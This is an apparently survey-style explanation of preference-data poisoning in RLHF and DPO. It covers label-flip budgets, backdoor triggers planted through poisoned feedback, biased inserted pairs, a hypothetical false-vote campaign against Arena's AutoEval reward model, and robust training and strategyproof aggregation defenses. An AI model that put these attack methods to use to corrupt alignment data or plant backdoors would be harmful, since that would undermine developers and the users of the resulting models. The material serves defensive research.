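An attacker may want a specific result, not just a worse model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies how many labels such an attacker must flip. "Offline" means the developer collects all the labels before training. The attacker can see the whole dataset and flip any label, but cannot change the prompts or answers.

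The analysis covers a simplified form of DPO. Each answer has a fixed list of numerical features, which the attacker knows, and the model learns only how much weight to give each feature. Under these assumptions, flipping a given label changes the gradient of the training loss by the same vector whatever the model has learned so far, just as a flipped leaderboard vote always counts for 1.

The attacker's task is then like making exact change. Training stops where the slope is zero. At the attacker's target, the slope on honest data is some vector g, and the attacker needs a set of flips whose vectors add up to −g. Because no feature list is longer than 1, each flip contributes a vector of length at most 2β. This gives a minimum:

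number of flips ≥ (length of g) / 2β

If β is 0.1 and g has length 2, the attacker needs at least 10 flips. The loss is a sum over all labels, so collecting twice as many similar labels roughly doubles both g and the minimum number of flips. As on a leaderboard, a given change takes more manipulation when there is more honest data. Yang and colleagues cite a similar result by Nika and colleagues (2025) for attackers who insert false labels.

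The number of label flips needed can be much higher than the lower bound, and some targets are impossible to reach because no set of flips adds up to the right vector. Finding the smallest set that works is computationally hard in general, so the researchers developed two approximate methods.

They tested both methods on small samples from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit votes. In one test with 50 labels, both methods found all seven flips that led to the target. After retraining, the model was about 19 times as far from the honestly trained model as from the target. In a larger test, they flipped 10 of 401 labels, or 2.5%.

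The researchers built each target by choosing the flips first, so they knew that a small attack existed. The tests show that an attacker can find such flips, but the percentages don't measure how vulnerable a typical dataset is. Seven or ten flips might not be enough to reach a target chosen for other reasons.

The same mathematics can rule out attacks. If g is too long for any K flips to cancel, no attack with K flips can reach that target. Unlike the certificates for leaderboard claims, this guarantee covers only one target at a time, and the developer has to guess what the attacker wants.

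Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, explain why a large dataset can give an attacker many ways to corrupt a reward model. If a developer trains a reward model with 4,000 fixed features on 160,000 labels, many different sets of label flips produce the same model, and the attacker can choose the set with the fewest flips. More features leave fewer such sets, so the attack requires more flips.

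To test this on full language models, the researchers started with an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model's answers longer. Their method reduced the number of flips by 20% to 30% on HH-RLHF and by 8% to 13% on a dataset less than half as large. It did not reduce the number on a dataset of 3,820 labels, which had fewer labels than some of the models had features. On HH-RLHF, using fewer flips also weakened the attack. For one model, the original attack made answers 55% longer, while the version with 30% fewer flips made them 27% longer.

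### Earlier work on hidden triggers

Most of the best-known low figures come from experiments with *backdoors*. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger, such as an unusual word. The model behaves normally without the trigger, which makes the attack hard to notice.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a rater who adds a trigger to prompts and labels the more harmful answer as better. Corrupting 0.5% of the data cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 75% to 44%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, even with 10% of the data corrupted. But in models with up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to corrupt about 5% of the data for the backdoor to survive the whole RLHF process. After the reward model is trained, the language model writes its own answers,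 which the attacker cannot choose or label.

DPO has no separate second stage. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, found that 0.5% of the data, about 212 of 42,537 examples, could plant a backdoor through DPO. This figure depends on three conditions:

- **A trigger:** without one, even well-chosen flips had to make up about 25% of the data to match random flips of 50%.
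- **Chosen examples:** the attacker first trained a model on clean data and used it to pick the most influential pairs.
- **Repeated training:** after two passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the triggered answers at 2.09 out of 5, against 1.99 for random examples. After five passes the ratings were 3.42 and 2.26.

Randomly picked examples had to make up about 4% of the data to reach the same level as the deliberately chosen 0.5%. The 0.5% figure therefore applies to a well-informed attacker who can edit prompts, and is weak evidence about the effect of careless or dishonest clicking.

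An attacker who can insert whole preference pairs does not need a trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added pairs that favoured answers praising or criticising a named organisation or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. When the added pairs equalled 1% to 5% of the original data, the reward model scored these answers above the raters' original choices 80% to 95% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%. In most experiments, one round of further training at least doubled how often the language model produced such answers. Training the language model and the reward model on separate data reduced the effect.

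A learned preference doesn't always show up in what a model writes. In an experiment from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the DPO pairs favoured answers with a negative attitude to AI. The models learned this preference on nearly all the corrupted training pairs, but it generalised only partly to new prompts. DPO makes one answer more likely relative to another, so both can remain unlikely. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a study of how ordinary users' feedback can plant false content in a model, corrupting 10% of 2,000 DPO pairs affected about 5% of open-ended answers.

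Since 2024, several groups have changed the training loss to limit such damage (see "Training methods that tolerate false labels"), for example in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026).

### How leaderboard votes reach training data

A false vote on Arena can end up in training data in several ways, most directly through public datasets. In July 2023, LMSYS (2023) released 33,000 conversations with votes and presented them as valuable preference data, citing an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on such data for Llama 2. LMArena (2025) released another 140,000 conversations. If Arena later identifies some votes as suspicious, it can remove them from the ranking but not from copies that developers have already downloaded.

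According to its current policy, Arena also shares conversation data privately with developers when it tests their unreleased models, to help improve those models. Singh and colleagues found that a few companies had received much more of the site's data than others.

Votes can also affect training indirectly, by influencing which reward model developers choose. In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Frick, Li and colleagues turned 16,038 Arena votes into a test that can guide this choice. False votes in the test could favour a reward model that shares their bias.

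Since July 2026, Arena has also trained its own reward model for AutoEval, a system that scores new models before enough people have voted on them. Arena trains the reward model on millions of comparisons from the live site. AutoEval takes a real prompt with another model's answer, has the new model answer the same prompt, and scores both answers. It converts the difference between the scores into a fractional vote, such as 0.7 of a win, and combines these votes with human votes on other models in the usual ranking calculation. A score takes less than an hour and carries an "AutoEval" label until enough human votes arrive.

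To check AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and scored models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the better one more than 90% of the time. That is accurate enough to estimate a new model's rank, but not to confirm a 7-point lead like the one at the top of the text leaderboard in November 2026.

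In AutoEval, false votes affect more than the scores of the models being compared. A reward model learns from the answers themselves, so false votes could teach it to favour a certain style or opinion and raise the scores of future models that share it. An attacker who wants this only has to recognise the kind of answer to promote, not the model that wrote it.

Suppose the training data contain 5 million votes, including 5,000 in one language, and 60% of those 5,000 favour shorter answers. Inserting just over 1,000 votes for longer answers, about 0.02% of all votes, would reverse the majority in that language. Almost any pair of answers with different lengths would work, so the attacker might need little more than 1,000 prompts, compared with 45,000 in the simulated campaign that took a model from second to first place. It is unclear whether a real reward model would learn a separate preference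 for one language from so few votes.

Arena's check might not expose such an attack, because it measures how well the reward model matches human votes, and an attacker who keeps adding the same kind of false votes to the live site will shift both in the same direction. A better test would use comparisons from raters Arena knows to be honest, especially if it covered rare languages and subjects separately.

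## Training methods that tolerate false labels

Most preference datasets have only one label for each pair of answers, so a developer cannot outvote a false label or, as CURATRON does, clean a full table of comparisons. The developer can instead change the training loss so that false labels do less damage. The right change depends on how the errors arose, and a loss that removes almost all the effect of random errors can make a deliberate attack worse.

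### Random flips at a known rate

Suppose every label has the same chance e of being false, whatever the prompt, and the developer knows e. In 2024, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a version of DPO that corrects for this by combining two losses for each pair, one for the label in the data and one for the opposite label. Call their weights a and b. If the label in the data is true, the combined loss is a · ℓ(true) + b · ℓ(false). If it is false, the two losses swap places. The average is therefore

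[(1 − e)a + e·b] · ℓ(true) + [e·a + (1 − e)b] · ℓ(false)

This equals the loss on the true label if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0, which gives

a = (1 − e) / (1 − 2e) and b = −e / (1 − 2e)

At a flip rate of 20%, the given label has a weight of 1.33 and the opposite label a weight of −0.33, so a label for answer A counts as 1.33 wins for A, and a label for answer B counts as −0.33 wins for A. In the earlier example, random flips at this rate reduced A's share of the labels from 80% to 68%. The corrected average is 0.68 × 1.33 − 0.32 × 0.33 = 0.80, the true share.

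The correction also increases the variance. An ordinary label is 0 or 1, while the two corrected values are 1/(1 − 2e) apart, so the variance is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2e)².

| Flip rate | Weight of the given label | Weight of the opposite label | Variance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | 25 |
| 49% | 25.5 | −24.5 | 2,500 |

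For a nearly even pair, the last column also shows how many times as many labels the developer needs for the same precision. At 50%, the formula divides by zero.

If each pair has only one label and the network is large enough to memorise each pair separately, the corrected loss also falls without limit, so the developer has to stop training early or add a penalty. As the network becomes certain of a label, the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the score gap shrinks to zero, but the gradient of the corrected loss shrinks only to a − 1, or 0.33 at a 20% flip rate. The gap therefore keeps growing unless labels for the other answer stop it.

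Overestimating the flip rate has a similar effect. If 95% of raters prefer A and the true flip rate is 10%, A gets 86% of the labels. A developer who assumes 20% would calculate a corrected share of 110%, which no finite score gap can produce.

### Why targeted flips break the correction

The correction multiplies a share's distance from 50% by 1/(1 − 2e), whether the share is above or below 50%. Suppose an attacker flips 30% of all labels but concentrates the flips, so that A's share on one topic falls from 80% to 40%. Correcting for a 30% flip rate then lowers that share further, from 40% to 25%, which strengthens the false preference.

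In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), Yang, Xu and Lai tested the correction against random flips and against their own targeted attack. They used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences and flipped 30% of the labels in each test. The model was the simplified form of DPO from their earlier attack study, with 384 feature weights. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical, to measure how far the model's choices among 100 candidate answers were from those of a policy trained on clean labels.

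The correction reduced the distance from 0.041 to 0.010 when labels were flipped at random. Under the targeted attack, it increased the distance from 0.289 to 1.079, even though the researchers had given it the exact share of flipped labels.

### A correction term for each label

Developers rarely know the flip rate, and careless or biased raters don't make mistakes at random. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume only that few labels are false. Their method gives each label i its own correction term δᵢ. If d is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, the loss for one label is

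−log σ(d + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ|

A large correction δᵢ accounts for a label as a mistake, so the network does not have to change its rewards to fit that label. The penalty λ, between 0 and 1, prevents the corrections from accounting for every label this way.

For a given network, the best correction has a simple formula. Raising δᵢ slightly reduces the first term at a rate of 1 − σ(d + δᵢ) and increases the penalty at a rate of λ. It is therefore worth raising δᵢ until the two rates are equal, or leaving it at zero if the first is already smaller. But 1 − σ(d + δᵢ) is also the strength with which the label pulls on the network's rewards, so

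pull of one label = the smaller of 1 − σ(d) and λ

The penalty caps the pull of every label at λ. With λ = 0.5, a pull of 0.62 drops to 0.5, while a pull of 0.38 stays the same. Recalculating the corrections at each training step takes almost no extra computation, and the method also works with DPO.

### Why many false labels can still win

Capping each label's influence does not limit the combined influence of many labels that favor the same option. If 700 of 1,000 labels comparing A and B favor A, the ordinary fit predicts that raters choose A 70% of the time. With a cap of λ = 0.3, the two sides balance when the prediction p satisfies 700 × (1 − p) = 300 × 0.3, which gives about 87%.

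| Labels for A | Labels for B | Ordinary prediction for A | Prediction with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 90% | 97% |
| 700 | 300 | 70% | 87% |
| 550 | 450 | 55% | 75% |
| 499 | 501 | 49.9% | 30% |

If the labels for B are mistakes, the first two rows show an improvement. In the third row, the method would also shrink the influence of 450 raters who honestly disagree. In the last row, an attacker has flipped just over half the labels, and the cap turns a near-tie into a clear preference for the wrong answer.

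Bukharin and colleagues prove a limit on the error for a simplified setting with a finite number of prompts and answers. With s false labels among n, the squared error is at most a constant times

s/n + m/n

where m is the number of possible prompt-and-answer combinations. The error shrinks at the same rate as with clean data if s is no larger than m. If a fixed share of labels is false, the first term never shrinks, however much data the developer collects.

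This theorem shows that an ordinary fit with bounded rewards can tolerate a small number of false labels, but it does not show that the corrections help. The theorem sets the penalty so high that the cap on each label's pull is 1, and no label's pull exceeds 1. Every correction is therefore zero, which makes the method the same as the ordinary fit.

### Tests on a language model and simulated robots

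The evidence for the corrections comes from experiments. The researchers used DPO to train Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on human preferences about dialogue and about summaries of Reddit posts. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 800 prompts per task.

| Training method | Dialogue win rate | Summary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
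| DPO with per-label corrections | 64.1% | 62.1% |
| Dropping doubtful labels and retraining | 55.1% | 62.6% |

These results are promising, but a win rate from 800 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so chance could account for much of a four-point lead. When the researchers flipped more labels at random, the corrections still outperformed ordinary DPO.

At the end of training, 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels had a correction above zero. Claude agreed with these labels less often than with the others, which suggests that the method finds doubtful ones. The percentages depend on the choice of λ, so they are not estimates of the error rate.

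In experiments with three simulated robots, the researchers knew the true reward, so they could concentrate the errors on the pairs with the clearest difference. With 25% of labels flipped in this way, robots trained with the ordinary loss earned between 8% and 21% of what training on the true reward achieved. The corrections improved the results for all three robots, but only to between 16% and 26%.

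### Dropping the least plausible labels

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) covers an attacker who can read the whole dataset before choosing which comparisons to alter, up to a share ε of the data. The attacker can change the descriptions of the answers as well as the labels. The developer must know ε or an upper bound on it.

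In each round, their method keeps the fraction 1 − ε of labels that are most probable under the current rewards, then fits new rewards to those labels. It stops when another round would barely improve the fit. Statisticians call this a *trimmed* likelihood.

Trimming introduces its own error, because the least probable labels include honest minority views. If 600 of 1,000 honest labels favour A and the method drops 10%, all 100 dropped labels favour B, and A's share rises from 60% to 67%.

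The next stage trains a policy, the rule that chooses actions or answers. When the data leave some rewards uncertain, the method collects all the reward functions that fit the labels nearly as well as the best one. It then looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. This cautious choice avoids answers that look good only because there is little data about them.

### Error growth and data coverage

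No algorithm can protect a topic that has few comparisons in the data, because an attacker with even a small budget can alter all of them. The guarantees therefore depend on an assumption about *coverage*, which is how well the comparisons represent the differences that matter between answers. The error in the table is how much less expected reward the trained policy gets than a good target policy.

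| What the data must cover | How the error grows | Reduction in ε needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction in which answers can differ | almost in proportion to ε | to about 1/2 |
| The differences between the target policy and the data | ε^(1/4) | to 1/16 |
| The same differences, with the target's average features also well represented | √ε | to 1/4 |

Mandal and colleagues assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features. Their guarantee for full coverage also requires coverage in every direction to be at least five times the corruption rate ε. Spreading the data over more features leaves less coverage for each. For single-step answers and a vector of 384 features scaled to a length of at most 1, coverage can be at most 4/384, so the guarantee applies only when at most about 0.2% of the data is corrupted.

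The guarantee with √ε requires at least d⁴/ε² comparisons for d features, ignoring constant factors. With 384 features and 1% corruption, that is about 200 trillion comparisons.

These results show how corruption and coverage interact, but they provide little evidence about present-day language models. The researchers ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world, where an agent moves between squares, and left language models for later work.

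### Removing the labels that could do most harm

Trimming by plausibility requires judging which labels look false. The October 2026 study by Yang, Xu and Lai avoids this by relying on an earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that each flipped label causes a fixed shift in the gradient of simplified DPO. The length of this shift is β times the distance between the two answers' features. It is the same whether or not someone has already flipped the label, so a developer can calculate it from corrupted data.

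Trim-K assumes that the attacker flipped at most K labels and removes the K pairs whose flips could shift the gradient most. It then trains with ordinary DPO on the rest. A variant keeps all the pairs but gives those K less weight.

Write sⱼ for the j-th largest possible shift and N for the number of pairs. Whatever K labels the attacker flips, the gradient differs from that of clean training by at most

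(K·sₖ₊₁ + s₁ + … + sₖ)/N + K·sₖ₊₁/(N − K)

The first part covers the loss of honest data, and the second covers flipped labels among the remaining pairs. If training stays within a bounded region, a limit on the gradient error also limits how far the trained policy moves from the clean one.

This bound gives no reason to prefer Trim-K over ordinary DPO, because the explicit guarantee is never better than the one without trimming. Without trimming, K flips can shift the gradient by at most (s₁ + … + sₖ)/N, and the first part of the Trim-K bound includes that same expression. A tighter version uses the actual effect of removing the pairs, but the developer would need clean labels to calculate it. The researchers note that their guarantees do not rank the methods.

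The results differ greatly between attacks. The table gives each policy's distance from clean training, and the last three columns are for training with 30% of labels flipped. The "highest-impact" attack flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. The methods with a penalty penalize moving away from the starting policy.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
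|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Known-rate correction | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Trim-K almost removed the effect of the highest-impact flips but slightly increased the damage from the targeted attack. It removed 48,000 pairs, which included only 42% of the targeted flips. The share of flipped labels in the remaining data therefore fell from 30% to 25%, and Trim-K also removed many honest labels.

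The penalty produced most of the improvement against the targeted attack. The attacker's target was as far from the starting policy as the clean policy was, but in the opposite direction. A policy that stays near the start is partly protected from such an attack, but it also learns less from honest labels, so the penalty makes the result 0.069 worse when there is no attack.

Whether the penalty is worth using depends on the size of the attack. In smaller tests on three datasets, a targeted attack on 5% of labels did less damage than the penalty. With 20% or 30% of labels flipped, Trim-K with a penalty came closer to the results of training on clean labels than ordinary DPO did on all three datasets.

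Choosing K is also difficult. With 20% of labels flipped, the researchers tried several values and picked the one that brought the policy closest to one trained on clean labels. For Trim-K without a penalty, that value was zero, meaning no trimming, in eight of nine runs. A developer without a clean policy for comparison could not choose K this way.

In larger models, the effect of a flipped label changes during training, so the guarantees no longer hold. The researchers also tried a neural network with eight hidden units, recalculating the possible shifts every 500 steps. This improved the results a little, but the network was far smaller than a language model.

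### Stopping when enough labels fit

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) trains diffusion policies, which control a robot by refining random noise into a sequence of movements. It also uses an upper bound on false labels, but to set a target for how many labels the policy should agree with. If at most a share γ of the labels is false, a policy with the right preferences must agree with at least 1 − γ of them, so the method aims for that share instead of trying to fit every label.

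In theory, each label gives a policy one vote or none, but in practice the vote is the policy's predicted probability p of the label, so that training can improve the policy gradually. This changes the pull of a single label from 1 − p, as in ordinary DPO, to p(1 − p). When p is 0.05, the pull falls from 0.95 to about 0.05. The per-label corrections limit the pull of an implausible label, whereas this method reduces it almost to zero. The drawback is that the policy also learns little from true labels to which it gives a very low probability.

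Before training, the policy gives every label a probability of 50%. With γ = 0.45, the loss becomes nearly flat once the average probability passes about 55%. Much of the method's resistance to false labels may therefore come from stopping early, before the policy has fitted them.

Vatsa and colleagues prove only that the right policy is among those that agree with enough labels, and other policies can qualify too. With 1,000 labels and γ = 0.3, any policy that agrees with at least 700 of them qualifies, even if an attacker prefers it. The proof also assumes that honest raters never choose the worse option by chance.

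The researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to adopt a preferred behaviour, such as passing an obstacle on the left. In the obstacle task, the preferred behaviour rose from 20% of runs before training to 88% with clean labels and 84% with 30% of the labels flipped. In a block-stacking task, it rose from 26% to 52% with clean labels, but only to 41% with 30% flipped.

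Two features made the tests easier. On two of the five tasks, the researchers set γ according to the true flip rate. They also paired every good run with every bad one and then flipped labels at random. With ten runs of each kind and a 30% flip rate, a good run would still win about seven of its ten comparisons, so its correct labels would usually outnumber the false ones. None of the tests included an attacker who chose which labels to flip.

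### False labels that arrive during training

An attacker has one chance to corrupt the labels in a fixed dataset, but in *online* training, new labels keep arriving as the model learns. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it and can flip at most C labels in total.

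The method gives less weight to a comparison when earlier data provide little information about the features involved, because a false label could then change the estimate substantially. The algorithm sets this weight before the label arrives, so the attacker cannot increase a label's weight by flipping it.

The method is also *risk-sensitive*. It maximises the average result in the worst share α of cases, instead of the average over all cases. Over K rounds, the total loss compared with the best policy grows at most as

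(d/κ) · √(K/α) + d·C/(κα)

apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here d is the number of features and κ measures how strongly a rater's choices respond to differences in reward. The first term is the cost of learning from honest but noisy labels, and the second is the cost of corruption.

Corruption does much more harm when a method focuses on rare bad outcomes, because a few false labels about the worst cases can distort most of what the method is meant to improve. If α is 5%, the second term is 20 times as large as for the ordinary average, while the first is only about 4.5 times as large.

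If the number of flipped labels is fixed, they add less to the average loss per round as the number of rounds K grows, because the second term does not grow with K. If the attacker flips a constant share of new labels, C grows with K and the average loss per round does not fall to zero. In Ni and Lai's simulations of four attacks, the weighting reduced the total loss compared with the same method without weights.

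### Assumptions and tests compared

All of these methods except the per-label corrections require the developer to supply a corruption rate or an upper bound on it, and the corrections still require the developer to choose λ.

| Method | Assumption about false labels | Corruption tolerated | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-rate correction | Random flips at a known rate | Any rate below 50%, with enough labels | 384-weight policy in the October 2026 comparison |
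| Per-label corrections | Few false labels | A number that grows more slowly than the dataset | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters |
| Trimmed likelihood | An attacker alters at most a share ε, and the data have good coverage | Small ε, with an error that grows as ε, √ε or ε^(1/4) | Grid-world simulation |
| Trim-K | An attacker flips at most K labels | No fixed limit, but the guaranteed error grows with K | 384-weight policy |
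| RoDiF | At most a share γ is false | Random flips of up to 40% in tests, with no guarantee of finding the right policy | Robot policies with an 18-layer image network |
| Weighted online training | An attacker flips at most C labels | No fixed limit, but the guaranteed loss grows with C/α | Simulated decision problems |

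## Raters with their own interests, and honest minorities

Some people who submit false labels want to ruin the result. Others sincerely prefer one kind of answer and exaggerate to pull the result towards it. A platform has to limit or remove a saboteur's influence, but it can discourage exaggeration by choosing an aggregation rule under which raters gain nothing from it.

### Exaggeration and the median

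Suppose five raters say an answer should be 100, 100, 200, 200 and 300 words long. The mean is 180 and the median is 200. If the last rater reports 10,000 instead of 300, the mean rises to 2,120 and the median stays at 200.

A saboteur might report 100, but a rater who sincerely wants 300 words would not, because the result would overshoot. If the platform uses the mean, this rater's best report is 9, which brings the mean to exactly 3. If it uses the median, no false report helps, because any number above 2 leaves the median at 2 and any number below 2 lowers it, further from the 3 this rater wants.

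A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. The economist Hervé Moulin studied this property of the median in a 1980 paper. The median is strategyproof whenever each rater has one ideal value and likes a result less the further it is from that value. It also limits sabotage as long as most raters are honest, which is why Byzantine Spectral Ranking uses it.

### How one rater can distort training

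A pairwise preference label doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers an answer, but someone who labels many pairs can still exaggerate by choosing as a person with stronger or different preferences would. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this for raters whose reward is a weighted sum of an answer's known features. The developer wants the highest average reward across all raters. A dishonest rater picks false weights and labels every pair accordingly.

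One of their examples has two raters and two features, say detail and warmth. Rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about warmth.

| | Detail | Warmth | Reward for rater 1 | Reward for rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

With honest labels, answer A wins with a total reward of 1, against 0.75 for answer B. Rater 1 then pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. Answer A now seems worth nothing to rater 1, so its total falls to 0.5 and answer B wins. Rater 1's real reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while rater 2's falls to zero.

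The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off rater, if rater 2 values both features equally. Rater 1 pretends that answer A is worthless to them, so they appear to be the worst-off and get answer B. A rule that protects people whom the majority's choice serves badly can therefore also reward people who pretend to be badly served.

In the worst case, one dishonest rater can make a method that maximises average reward choose an answer that is almost worthless to everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this with a rater who claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody values. Their proof needs the honest raters to have very weak preferences, because one person could not outweigh them this way if most felt strongly. With 100 raters, each honest preference is about 1% as strong as the false one, so the 99 honest raters together barely balance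 the liar.

### What truthfulness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward.

Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others. All ten share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice gives a total reward of 9.9, while any rater's favourite gives about 1. But a strategyproof rule cannot reliably find this compromise. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, a rule that chooses among three or more answers without using chance is strategyproof only if it always follows the same rater. Strategyproof rules that use chance can only pick randomly between following a single rater and choosing from a fixed pair of answers, and if there are many possible compromises, a fixed pair will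 rarely include the right one.

The theorem does not cover choices between just two answers, where a simple majority vote is strategyproof. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show when standard RLHF is strategyproof. It assumes that raters can change which answer they pick but not how strongly they seem to prefer it. Roughly, if eight of ten raters choose the short answer, the trained model gives the short answer 80% of the time. A rater who votes against their own preference only makes the model give their preferred answer less often.

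This result requires the pairs in training to resemble those in use, and the model to choose between answers in proportion to the learned probabilities. In practice, the second stage of RLHF pushes a model towards the highest-scoring answers, so the result may not hold.

### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm called the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*. An MLE is a maximum-likelihood estimate, which here means a separate Bradley-Terry fit to each rater's labels. The algorithm has three steps:

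1. Estimate each rater's feature weights, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature across raters. Because the individual weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
3. Score each possible policy using the least favourable weights in that range, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The algorithm relies on the assumption that a policy can set the average level of every feature independently. The best policy then maximizes each feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes each feature whose median weight is negative. Because only the sign matters, a majority vote between more and less decides each feature, and a rater gains nothing by exaggerating. The assumption fails in the two-answer example because more detail means less warmth. Real answers involve similar trade-offs, since adding detail usually adds length.

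Because the estimates contain errors, lying can still bring a small gain. With d features and n labels per rater, this gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), provided that each rater's labels cover all the policies that could result. The shortfall in average reward is at most on the order of

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

where the second term also depends on how well the labels cover the best policy. Halving both terms takes four times as many raters and 64 times as many labels from each, or 256 times as many labels in total. The method needs many labels from each identified rater, so it suits paid raters much better than Arena's occasional voters.

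The first term also depends on the median of many raters' weights approaching their average, which happens only if opinions are spread evenly around that average. Suppose eight raters slightly prefer short answers, with a weight of −1 on length, and two strongly prefer long ones, with a weight of +5. The average is +0.2, which means total reward is higher for long answers. But the median is −1, so the algorithm makes answers as short as possible. Adding more raters in the same proportions doesn't change this.

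The median resists exaggeration because it does not depend on how strongly people feel. If the developer used the average instead, two raters whose true weight was +1 could get long answers by claiming +5.

### Raters who want influence

In an earlier paper, *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) argue that a median scheme rewards misreporting, which seems to contradict the case for medians. In their setting, raters repeatedly report the probability that one answer is better than another, and the platform later learns which was better. Each rater wants as much weight as possible, and the median scheme uses only the middle report.

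Suppose three raters believe the probability is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The third can become the median by reporting 0.4, which moves the result from 0.5 to 0.4, further from what this rater believes. A rater who wants to be chosen would do this, even though one who cares about the result never would. Hao and Duan conclude that all the reports end up at one arbitrary value.

The two papers therefore differ on what raters want, and both conclusions can be right. In a May 2026 follow-up, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan cite Moulin's result and raise a different objection, that the median gives no extra weight to the most accurate rater even if everyone is honest.

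Their remedy in both papers is to multiply each rater's weight after every round by

1 − α · (average squared error)

where α controls how quickly inaccurate raters lose influence. Under this rule, honesty is the best strategy. If a rater believes the probability is 0.6, an honest report has an expected squared error of 0.24, while a report of 1 has an expected error of 0.40. Other rules can reward exaggeration. In an example from the 2026 paper, a rater gets full weight for an error of up to 0.2, half weight for an error of up to 0.5, and none otherwise. The same rater then expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting 0.6, but 0.6 from reporting 0.8.

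Over time, the average error under Hao and Duan's rule approaches or falls below that of the best single rater. In a simulation with five raters, the most accurate rater had more than 90% of the weight after 500 rounds.

The rule needs answers that someone can check later, such as whether a road was congested or a radio channel was free. Questions of taste have no such answer, and using the majority's view as the truth would penalise minorities for being honest. Hao and Duan show that a common method of estimating reliability from agreement lets raters gain weight by siding with the majority.

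Payments can encourage raters to be honest even when there is no correct answer to check against, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). One scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, also asks raters to predict how others will answer, and pays more for answers that are more common than predicted. An honest minority can therefore earn well if others underestimate its size.

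### Honest minorities that look like attackers

Suppose eight raters always choose the shorter answer and two sincerely prefer the longer one. Two attackers who vote against the consensus would produce the same votes, so no method can distinguish the honest minority from attackers using these votes alone.

The main objection to robust aggregation is that it can reduce the influence of honest minorities. The ordinary fit predicts that 80% of choices favour short answers. A correction for 20% random flips raises this to 100%, and the per-label corrections with λ = 0.3 raise it to 92.5%. A rater filter might drop the two dissenting raters or even count their votes in reverse. All of these changes bring the result closer to the truth if the two are attackers, but they remove some or all of the influence of a fifth of the raters if the two are honest.

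Telling the two cases apart takes other evidence:

- **Consistency across topics:** A person who likes long answers should still reject a long answer with an arithmetic mistake, and should usually agree with other raters when both answers are equally long. Someone who always votes in reverse would fail these checks, but an attacker who lies only about length would pass them.
- **Verified identity:** This can show that two accounts belong to two people, so one person cannot pose as a fifth of the raters. It doesn't show that either of them is sincere.
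- **Known group membership:** If both raters are doctors and other doctors also prefer longer medical answers, a sincere preference becomes more likely. The group label has to come from a reliable source, because an attacker can claim to be a doctor.

The most convincing test is probably to ask new people. If a developer recruits 100 verified raters at random and about 20 prefer long answers, the preference is real, whatever motives the original two had. The standard error would be about 4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a fifth of the population from almost nobody.

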